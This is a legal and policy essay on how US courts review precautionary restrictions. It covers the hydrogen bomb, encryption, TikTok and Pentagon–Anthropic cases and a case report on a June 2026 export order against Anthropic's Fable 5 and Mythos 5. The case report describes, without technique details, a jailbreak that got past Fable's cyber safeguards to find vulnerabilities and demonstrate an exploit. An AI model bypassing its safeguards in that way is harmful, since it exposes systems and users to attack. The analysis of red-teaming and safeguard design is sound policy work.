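US courts have ruled on restrictions meant to prevent a disaster that had not happened yet. The rulings show how much proof of danger judges accepted and whether they expected officials to consider milder measures. They are weaker evidence of whether a restriction was needed, because a judge can uphold a measure that turns out to be useless.

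### The hydrogen bomb article

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government tried to stop a political magazine from printing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on interviews, visits to weapons plants and published sources. But the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design even when a private citizen works it out, and it lets the government ask a court to block publication.

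The secretaries of state and defence submitted statements that the article would make other countries more likely to build hydrogen bombs. The magazine's experts replied that a competent physicist could work out the design from public material, including an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Judge Robert Warren accepted that Morland had not written a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industrial effort. He still thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop one faster.

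Warren blocked publication in March. He thought that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe free speech, but that wrongly letting it publish would be much worse because it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He did not estimate how likely that was.

The government had offered to help rewrite the article without the secret material, and Warren had suggested mediation, but the magazine refused both of these milder measures. His order covered only the restricted technical information, which he thought readers did not need to debate nuclear policy.

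The injunction lasted about six months. During that time it emerged that officials had declassified reports on the subject by mistake and that the public library at Los Alamos had held them. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, described a similar design. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. No appeals court ruled on the injunction.

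A government defending an AI restriction could cite *Progressive*, because Warren accepted an uncertain chance of enormous harm as grounds for an order. But that order was temporary and covered one article, a much lighter burden than exclusive control. The restriction also stopped being suitable once a newspaper had printed similar material, because restraining the magazine no longer protected anyone. A foreign release could undermine exclusive control in the same way. An AI restriction might stay useful for longer than the injunction did, since a company can let people use a model without revealing its weights, whereas publishing an article reveals all of its contents.

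### Encryption code

In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software much like a weapon, because it could stop intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a licence to post the source code of an encryption method online, where foreigners could read it. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, also needed a licence to post programs for a course on computers and the law. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing encryption code but required a licence for the electronic version.

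In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the government argued that its export rules for encryption code targeted what the code could do, not the ideas in it. An appeals panel ruled against the government by two to one. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague security grounds, had no firm deadline in some cases, and faced no meaningful court review. It did not deny the threat to intelligence gathering. The appeals court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place.

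In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, though it applied only intermediate scrutiny. It said national security could outweigh the interest in sharing code, but the government had to show real harms that the rules would actually reduce. The evidence did not settle this, so the court sent the case back to the trial judge.

By then the government had changed the rules. From January 2000, people could post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they sent officials a copy or the web address. As a result, neither appeal produced a lasting ruling on whether security had required the licences. The change shows that a notification requirement can replace a licence once a capability is widely available, and the same could happen with a hazardous AI model. It does not prove that the licences had always been unnecessary,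 because strong encryption had spread abroad in the meantime.

### TikTok's Chinese owner

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) concerned a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The government pointed out that TikTok collected extensive data on about 170 million American users, and that Chinese law could require ByteDance to hand it over. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent, under intermediate scrutiny. It deferred to the government's prediction that China could use the data for spying or blackmail, and did not require proof that China had already done so.

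TikTok had proposed several alternatives, including disclosure rules, limits on sharing data, and a security agreement that would have kept most American users' data in the United States under an American company's supervision. Under this milder test the government did not have to prove that each alternative would fail, but it had good evidence against the most serious one, the security agreement. Officials had negotiated with ByteDance over the agreement and concluded that some data would still reach China and that they could not adequately monitor compliance.

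Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that intermediate scrutiny was the right test, but thought the TikTok law was justified anyway, partly because officials had spent years exploring alternatives. He also welcomed the Court's refusal to consider classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The same issue could arise in AI cases, because the government may want to keep details of a dangerous capability secret.

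The TikTok ban took effect on 19 January 2025, but the next day President Trump ordered officials not to enforce it, and he repeatedly extended the delay. ByteDance kept control of the American business for another year, until a joint venture in which it held just under 20 percent took over. If officials asked a court to renew a restriction after tolerating the danger for a year, a judge might reasonably doubt that they needed it, although the delay does not show that the threat was false.

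A government defending exclusive control could follow the *TikTok* example by trying to negotiate vetted access with developers and recording exactly where that approach fell short. The precedent would help less against an American laboratory, because the law in *TikTok* was based on control by a foreign adversary and let the app continue under another owner.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

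*Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026) deals more directly with what officials must record about less restrictive measures. It began as a contract dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

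On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to give way. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government took three measures:

- On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- The same day, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.
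- On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code.

Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It sued, and Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in its favour on 27 August.

### What section 3252 requires

Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. Congress passed the original version after a 2010 Senate report warned about counterfeit parts and malicious code in military supply chains. Just Security, a legal publication, calls the section a tailored power to override normal contracting and argues that Hegseth's statements went much further than it allows. In court, the government conceded that no statute supported the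 ban on all commercial dealings.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the conditions for a designation. The secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them. The procurement law therefore contains a necessity test, but the words "reasonably available" make it easier to meet than a strict least restrictive means test.

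Hegseth's determination and his letter to Anthropic both contained the required sentence, but nothing in the record named a milder measure or explained why it would fail. His six identical notices to congressional committees did not discuss alternatives. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later declared that the department had considered less restrictive means, but did not say which. Lin concluded that Hegseth had stated the finding without doing the reasoning the law requires. Sweden had lost the quarantine case *Enhorn* for a similar reason.

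The Pentagon's obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. The government answered that ordinary procurement powers would not address the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that this risk did not appear in the department's original risk assessment, and that ordinary rules already limit subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

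### The evidence that Anthropic was a risk

The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could do neither. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, the model does not change and Anthropic cannot access it or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test every new version before use. The government offered no contrary evidence but argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model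 whose inner workings are opaque.

The remaining claim was that officials could no longer trust Anthropic. The memo said the problem had begun as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" and had become unacceptable partly because the company was increasingly hostile in the press. This made it hard to deny that Anthropic's public criticism had influenced the decision, and suggested that a milder solution had recently seemed possible.

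Officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying the military. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, agencies were using or preparing to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and denied it fair notice. She also found that the designation did not meet the statutory definition, broke the required procedure and was arbitrary. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with some claims against individual agencies. The Pentagon remained free to choose another AI supplier.

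### The government's arguments

The government argued that the dispute was over contract terms and involved no speech. It said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused those terms in private. It also asked for the greatest possible deference to its predictions about supply chain risk, which it called a matter of special expertise. Judge Lin accepted that courts owe deference on national security but quoted the Supreme Court's statement in *Holder* that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

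The government conceded procedural errors but argued that they were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Judge Lin responded that Hegseth might have changed his mind with more complete information. Under the government's argument, an official could avoid a duty to consider alternatives by already being set on a decision.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government, made a stronger argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. A military has good reason not to depend on a company that may object to its operations. That is a reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin allowed, but not a reason to make a company that sells boots to the army stop using Claude in its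 accounts department.

### The designation that survived

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, section 4713 of title 41, which Congress passed in 2018. Challenges to designations under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Lin's ruling left the second designation in place.

The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* normally requires a joint recommendation from an agency's acquisition and information chiefs, and notice of it, before an exclusion, but makes an exception for urgent national security interests. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges in May that Hegseth had a duty to seek less intrusive measures and could simply have declined to buy the model. According to Notice & Comment,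 a blog on administrative law, the judges pressed both sides on whether there was a less intrusive way to end the relationship.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, describes a majority that disagreed with Lin on almost every major point:

| Issue | Lin's ruling on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit's ruling on section 4713 |
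|---|---|---|
| Risk to military systems | No concrete basis to expect sabotage | "Ample support" for finding a national security risk |
| Tasks that Claude refused | A problem with a commercial version, which Anthropic worked to fix | Evidence that built-in restrictions had repeatedly blocked government users |
| Reason for the designation | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
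| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Prompt, with a fair chance to respond |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The different laws cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the two courts also read the same events differently. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". The timing probably mattered too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that in April the court had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court had described the financial risk to one company as "relatively contained" and was reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

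Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority's reading, which relied on a dictionary for key parts of the law. Frazier argues that Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

### Lee's criticism and the state of the appeals

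Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026) outlines an argument by Thomas Lee, a law professor at Fordham University, that courts should not turn disputes over military AI contracts into constitutional cases. Lee does not consider it protected speech when a classified contractor campaigns publicly to control how the Pentagon uses its product. Even if it were, he argues, courts would have to weigh it against the president's command of the military. He also doubts that Anthropic suffered a real loss, because its valuation rose sharply after the ban. Lin had given little weight to a similar argument about the company's revenue, because her preliminary order had blocked the measures from 26 March.

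Lee's criticism mostly does not affect the part of the ruling about less intrusive measures. He thinks procurement laws already give contractors strong protection, as Lin held, and calls the D.C. Circuit's reliance on the urgency exception "suspect". He points out that Congress cannot undo a constitutional ruling. Congress could, however, amend section 3252 if it thought the duty to discuss alternatives was too demanding.

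Neither case is clearly over. The government appealed Lin's preliminary order in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin issued her final ruling in August, and Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, which the Clearinghouse still listed as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are fairly weak evidence for a prediction.

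### How far Lin's reasoning applies to hazardous AI

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude with fewer restrictions and said it feared that Anthropic would interfere. It never argued that Claude was too dangerous for other people to have. A court reviewing exclusive control over a pathogen model would face a different danger and probably a different motive. The finding of retaliation depended on evidence such as Hegseth's public attack on Anthropic's "arrogance". If a government restricted every model that failed the same published safety test, a developer would find retaliation much harder to prove.

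The alternatives would also differ. The Pentagon could protect its own systems by buying another company's model, but a government cannot protect the public from a pathogen model by declining to buy it. The government would have to compare exclusive control with vetted access or better safeguards, and it might have good reasons to think those alternatives would fail.

Lin required an explanation mainly because section 3252 refers to less intrusive measures. She also relied on the general rule that an agency must not ignore an important aspect of a problem, but those measures were important here because Congress had said so. A developer would have a weaker argument under a law that did not mention them. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from this kind of review, so Lin's ruling is harder to use against the June 2026 export order.

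Other parts of her reasoning would apply more easily to laws restricting AI capabilities. If such a law required a finding that no milder measure was available, a court following Lin would not accept a bare statement that none was. Officials would have trouble defending a risk assessment that they wrote after announcing the result. They would also weaken their case by calling a developer too dangerous to hold a capability while asking it to supply that capability to the government.

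On alternatives, she ruled only that the record did not explain why ordinary procurement would be inadequate. She did not decide that it would have protected the military equally well. A few pages of serious analysis might have been enough on that point alone. A similar duty in an AI law would force officials to consider vetted access before choosing exclusive control, but it would not guarantee that they chose correctly.

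### When courts defer and when they ask for reasons

Judges in these cases deferred to officials most readily on the size of the threat, understandably, since judges know less about weapons or foreign intelligence and a mistake could be disastrous. They had further reason to defer when an order was temporary (*Progressive*), when Congress had made the judgment itself (*TikTok*), or when the country was at war. Lin was less willing to defer because the government had abandoned its main technical claim and officials had behaved as if the threat were not real.

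Judges can more easily check whether the government considered milder measures, because they can look for the analysis in the documents. In *TikTok*, the government could point to its negotiations with ByteDance. Hegseth offered only one sentence on milder measures, and Judge Lin rejected it because the statute required more. *Bernstein* suggests that courts may also require clear standards, deadlines and review when officials can block publication.

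The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this a tendency rather than a rule. Neither a government that wanted exclusive control over a hazardous capability nor a developer it excluded could be sure how a court would treat a bare finding, since a judge like Lin might not accept it and another judge might. Congress could reduce that uncertainty by letting officials act first in an emergency but requiring them to explain in writing within, say, 30 days why they rejected each milder measure. The restriction would lapse if they did not.

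## A case report: the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the public could not use them for 18 days. No court ruled on whether the order was justified, so anyone applying the tests to it has to rely on what officials, Anthropic and outside experts have disclosed.

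### From the launch to the shutdown

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers would be able to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. One clause stated that nothing in this section of the order authorised mandatory licensing of new models, but the clause did not stop officials from using powers they already had under other laws.

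Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the framework was due. The public got Fable, the version with stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. Only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, could use Mythos.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury secretary, and that the Commerce order ended a 24-hour scramble.

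Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by News Times, quotes its main terms. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

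Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

The second step came with conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick also kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments" (quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Reuters).

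### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, a White House adviser who had previously led its AI policy, gave the fullest public defence of the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account, in which a trusted partner of both sides had found a way through the barrier between Fable and the cyber capabilities of Mythos. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. They then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Sacks thought a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was plainly serious. His account is second-hand, since he was relaying what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

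Anthropic described a much smaller problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Anthropic said it had found that other public models could discover these vulnerabilities without any bypass. It also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities, despite thousands of hours of testing before the launch.

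Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But the claim is specific enough for Amazon or the government to check, since both had the original report.

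Anthropic's description also has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), she described them as prompts meant to support defensive work and saw no mass exploitation of the model.

The public still lacks several facts needed to settle the dispute. It knows Amazon's findings only through people who have seen them. When Rasser wrote in late July, it was unclear whether any third party had validated the findings before the order, or whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. Neither side has published a full record of what officials asked Amodei to do, what evidence they gave him and how long he had.

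### The evidence of a threat

Preventing cyberattacks on hospitals, banks or power grids is clearly an important aim, but the government would have difficulty showing that these models had created a danger that justified the order.

The letter did little to show that the restrictions were necessary. Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters story published by the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Bloomberg found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary, and Anthropic complained that it contained no specific details of the concern. These accounts are compatible, because an official can name a feared outcome without giving evidence that it is likely.

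Officials and unnamed sources also gave different reasons for acting, and each reason would call for a different remedy:

| Reported reason | Who gave it | A milder measure aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable could be jailbroken | Sacks | A patch, with closer monitoring until it was ready |
| A China-linked group might have reached Mythos | A source quoted by Semafor | Removing or investigating the partner concerned |
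| The government needed time to strengthen its own defences | An official quoted by Axios | A short delay with an end date |

The reports about China are thin. Semafor's claim about a China-linked group came from one person, and Anthropic answered that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak. But concern about Chinese access would explain why the order also covered Mythos. The jailbreak was a weak reason to take Mythos away from its users, because the flaw was in Fable's safeguards and Mythos was already limited to selected partners.

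The government's best argument concerns the capabilities behind the safeguards. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If one research team could get past Fable's safeguards within days of the launch, another might soon find a broader jailbreak. Officials did not have to wait for an attack to take that possibility seriously. However, a narrow jailbreak is limited evidence that a universal one will soon be found, and Anthropic says that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses.

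Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards the government might have been applying. The first bases restrictions on a model's marginal risk, while under the second a sensitive capability is enough, even if other models have it too. Hoefer takes the second, broader standard seriously because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But that standard would cover nearly every frontier model, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

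On the public evidence, the order would probably fail a test like the one in *Brown*, where the state bears the risk of uncertainty. A court as deferential as the majority in *Holder* might accept the order, at least for a few days. The EU's *Pfizer* standard falls in between. Amazon's test was more than conjecture, since it showed a real model doing something its developer had tried to prevent. But *Pfizer* also requires a scientific assessment of the risk that is as thorough as possible, and nobody has published one for the June order.

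Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for this kind of evidence in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the order, the names of the people who prepared them, and the results of testing other models against the same standard.

### Whether the order could work

The order could do little to prevent the behaviour described in Amazon's report. If Anthropic's comparison is right, an attacker who lost Fable on Friday evening could have found the same vulnerabilities with GPT-5.5 that night. A foreign attacker could also have used Kimi K2.7, which an order addressed to Anthropic could not restrict.

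The order could have done more against the larger danger of a universal jailbreak. If such a jailbreak would have exposed capabilities that no rival model had, taking Fable offline removed the easiest route to them. Whether the order was suitable therefore depends on how the government defines its aim. If officials meant to keep Mythos-level capabilities away from foreign attackers, the order was suitable, but Amazon's findings were only weak evidence that those capabilities were at risk.

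Parts of the order may have undermined its aim. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that barring Anthropic's foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A government worried about weak safeguards would normally want more skilled people testing them. Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again on 26 June but kept them from Fable, the model with the reported flaw, until 30 June.

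The focus on one company also raised questions about motive. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic. That dispute was already in court, and Sacks denied any connection between it and the order. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but argues that the process was inadequate even if the government's technical case was sound. A published test applied to every developer would have addressed much of this suspicion.

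### Patches, monitoring and narrower access

According to Sacks, the government tried a milder measure and Anthropic turned it down. Press reports give this some support. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. An official also told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

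But asking a company to withdraw a model is no milder for its users than ordering it to, because they lose the model either way. Only the request for a fix counts as a less restrictive alternative, and its value depends on whether Anthropic had enough information and time to fix the flaw. On 12 June the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, though it had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. If the exchange took about a day, it shows little about whether Anthropic would have fixed the flaw in a week.

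To fix the problem, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks risky ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user is told and an older model answers instead. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, which inconveniences ordinary users, but much less than losing Fable entirely would.

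The order may still have been necessary on its first day, because Anthropic needed time to train the classifier and the government may have needed a stopgap. Officials could also argue that Anthropic acted faster because its best models were offline. These arguments could justify a few days' suspension more easily than an open-ended one. As in *Enhorn*, where Sweden had to keep justifying a man's isolation, the government would have needed a new reason for each extension as milder measures became available.

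Anthropic was already keeping Fable users' data for 30 days to detect misuse and study jailbreaks. Officials might have had good reasons to think this monitoring inadequate, since a company can discover an attack too late to stop it. They have not publicly explained those reasons.

It seems the government could also have let trusted American users keep Mythos from the start, unless the suspected link to China made the existing partner list unreliable. On 26 June it let approved organisations use Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, while continuing to restrict Fable. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Officials evidently considered vetted access adequate for some very capable models.

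The government could also have written a narrower export rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation Lutnick cited deals with military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. His letter covered foreign nationals from every country. A rule limited to the listed countries would not have restricted Canadian programmers and British safety testers, who had no apparent connection to the stated risk. It might still have been hard to enforce, because Anthropic would have had to identify the nationality of users inside the United States. A rule based on where people connected from would have been easier to follow, although foreign agents could have hidden their location.

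### The burden on everyone else

The order targeted foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted this result and knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models down. If so, they used the nationality rule to impose a general ban under an export law. If they did not foresee the shutdown, they misjudged the order's effect. Either way, a court comparing burdens should count everyone who lost access, because restrictions are judged by their practical effects.

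Even perfect identity checks would not have confined the burden to foreigners. Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, has a development team that includes Canadians working from Canada. When Anthropic switched the models off, the team could no longer do its job, and Legion told a court that the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That is a litigant's description, and the models came back a week after Legion sued. Still, customers who had built products on Fable had no warning and no time to arrange a substitute.

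The burden was temporary and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most of Fable's users were probably only inconvenienced. But the known benefit was also small, because the demonstrated capability remained available elsewhere. The government's case would be stronger if it had unpublished evidence of a wider jailbreak or of foreign spies using Mythos. Without such evidence, it is difficult to justify cutting off a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

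### Notice, time limits and review

Anthropic had no formal notice before the order took effect. The letter explained how to apply for a licence to restore access, but it set no end date. Six days after the order, the four House members, who work on technology policy, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide, apparently because they did not know.

The government acted fairly quickly once talks began. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on 15 June, and service had partly returned to normal within three weeks. But that speed depended on both sides wanting a deal. A smaller developer without Anthropic's money or contacts might have waited much longer, since officials had no deadline for a decision.

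The terms of the settlement have similar weaknesses. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, in which he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". The conditions of 30 June extend to future models and have no announced expiry date, although a flaw in one model prompted the order. Anthropic has since promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. The executive order had made such access voluntary, but it is now less clearly voluntary for Anthropic, because Lutnick can reimpose the licence requirement if the company breaks its commitments.

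### Whether access is an export

Apart from proportionality, the order had a problem of legal authority, since even a sensible measure is unlawful if no statute permits it. US export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Harvard Law Review doubts that using a chatbot qualifies, because users see only its answers, not its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Rozenshtein suggests that dangerous answers might count as controlled technology, and finds the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face. But he also notes that in January the House had felt it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access.

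*Legion LegalTech v. United States* could have settled the question. Legion sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the order and asking the court to set it aside. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court therefore did not rule on whether the order was lawful, and another administration could try the same method.

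### Remedies proposed afterwards

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, wants Congress to create an independent review agency with emergency powers. His proposal matches the response to the seriousness of the problem:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | Patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Conditional release, narrower access and more detailed logging |
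| High-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
| Acute national security threat | Emergency order, classified review and escalation across government |

This would make looking for a milder measure part of the decision. By Anthropic's account, the June flaw belonged in the top row and needed only a patch, while by Sacks's account it belonged in one of the bottom two rows. The agency would still have to choose between the two accounts, but only after testing the claim.

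Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review for credible, acute threats. The agency could then issue a temporary order, followed by independent validation and a written decision within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, courts could review the result, and the order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. In June, the agency could have finished the 72-hour review by the Monday after the letter. The 30-day limit alone would not have shortened the shutdown, which lasted only 18 days. The main improvement would have come from checking Amazon's claim early and having a milder order available.

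Three days is very short for evaluating a frontier model. Rasser answers that the agency would only be checking a specific claim against earlier tests, because it would already have reviewed every frontier model for 30 days before release. That review would itself be a burden, including on safe models, though Rasser thinks it would mostly run alongside testing that developers already do. The government would also need more staff, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that now tests models, has roughly 30 people.

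Any graded system needs to distinguish narrow jailbreaks from serious ones. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would require, and how easily others could find the technique. The June flaw would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. A regulator could use such a scale, but should not let the developer under investigation apply it.

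Days before the order, Amodei had proposed in an essay, which Rozenshtein quotes, that the government be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that third-party assessment had shown to pose unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He and the administration agreed that the state should sometimes be able to stop a release. Third-party assessment would have addressed the lack of evidence in June, but "unacceptable" is a loose standard. A law based on it would also need to require officials to consider patches and vetted access first, or they could ban a model whenever they thought its risk too high.

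The draft bill that Anthropic offered lawmakers, published in October 2026, would make blocking a model much harder by requiring the government to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A narrow jailbreak whose results other public models could match would almost certainly not have met that standard. A judge would also have seen the evidence before millions of people lost access.

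The same standard could be too strict for a worse flaw. Suppose testers found a universal jailbreak for Fable but saw no sign that attackers knew about it. The potential harm might be catastrophic, but the government could struggle to prove it was imminent until someone began an attack. Rasser's temporary order would handle that case better, because officials could limit access while they checked the claim and would lose that power if they could not support the claim in time.

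## Controlled experiments: how much danger a capability adds

Before the June order, nobody had published a measurement of how much Fable 5's jailbreak would help an attacker. A government needs such measurements of marginal risk to show a pressing need under the Siracusa Principles or an "actual problem" under *Brown*, because there is no such need or problem if attackers could do just as well without the model.

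### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial measures how much better people perform a task with a model's help. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. The control group gets ordinary tools, usually the internet, and the other group gets the same tools plus an AI model. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. Random assignment should make the groups about equally skilled, so a large gap between their scores is probably due to the model.

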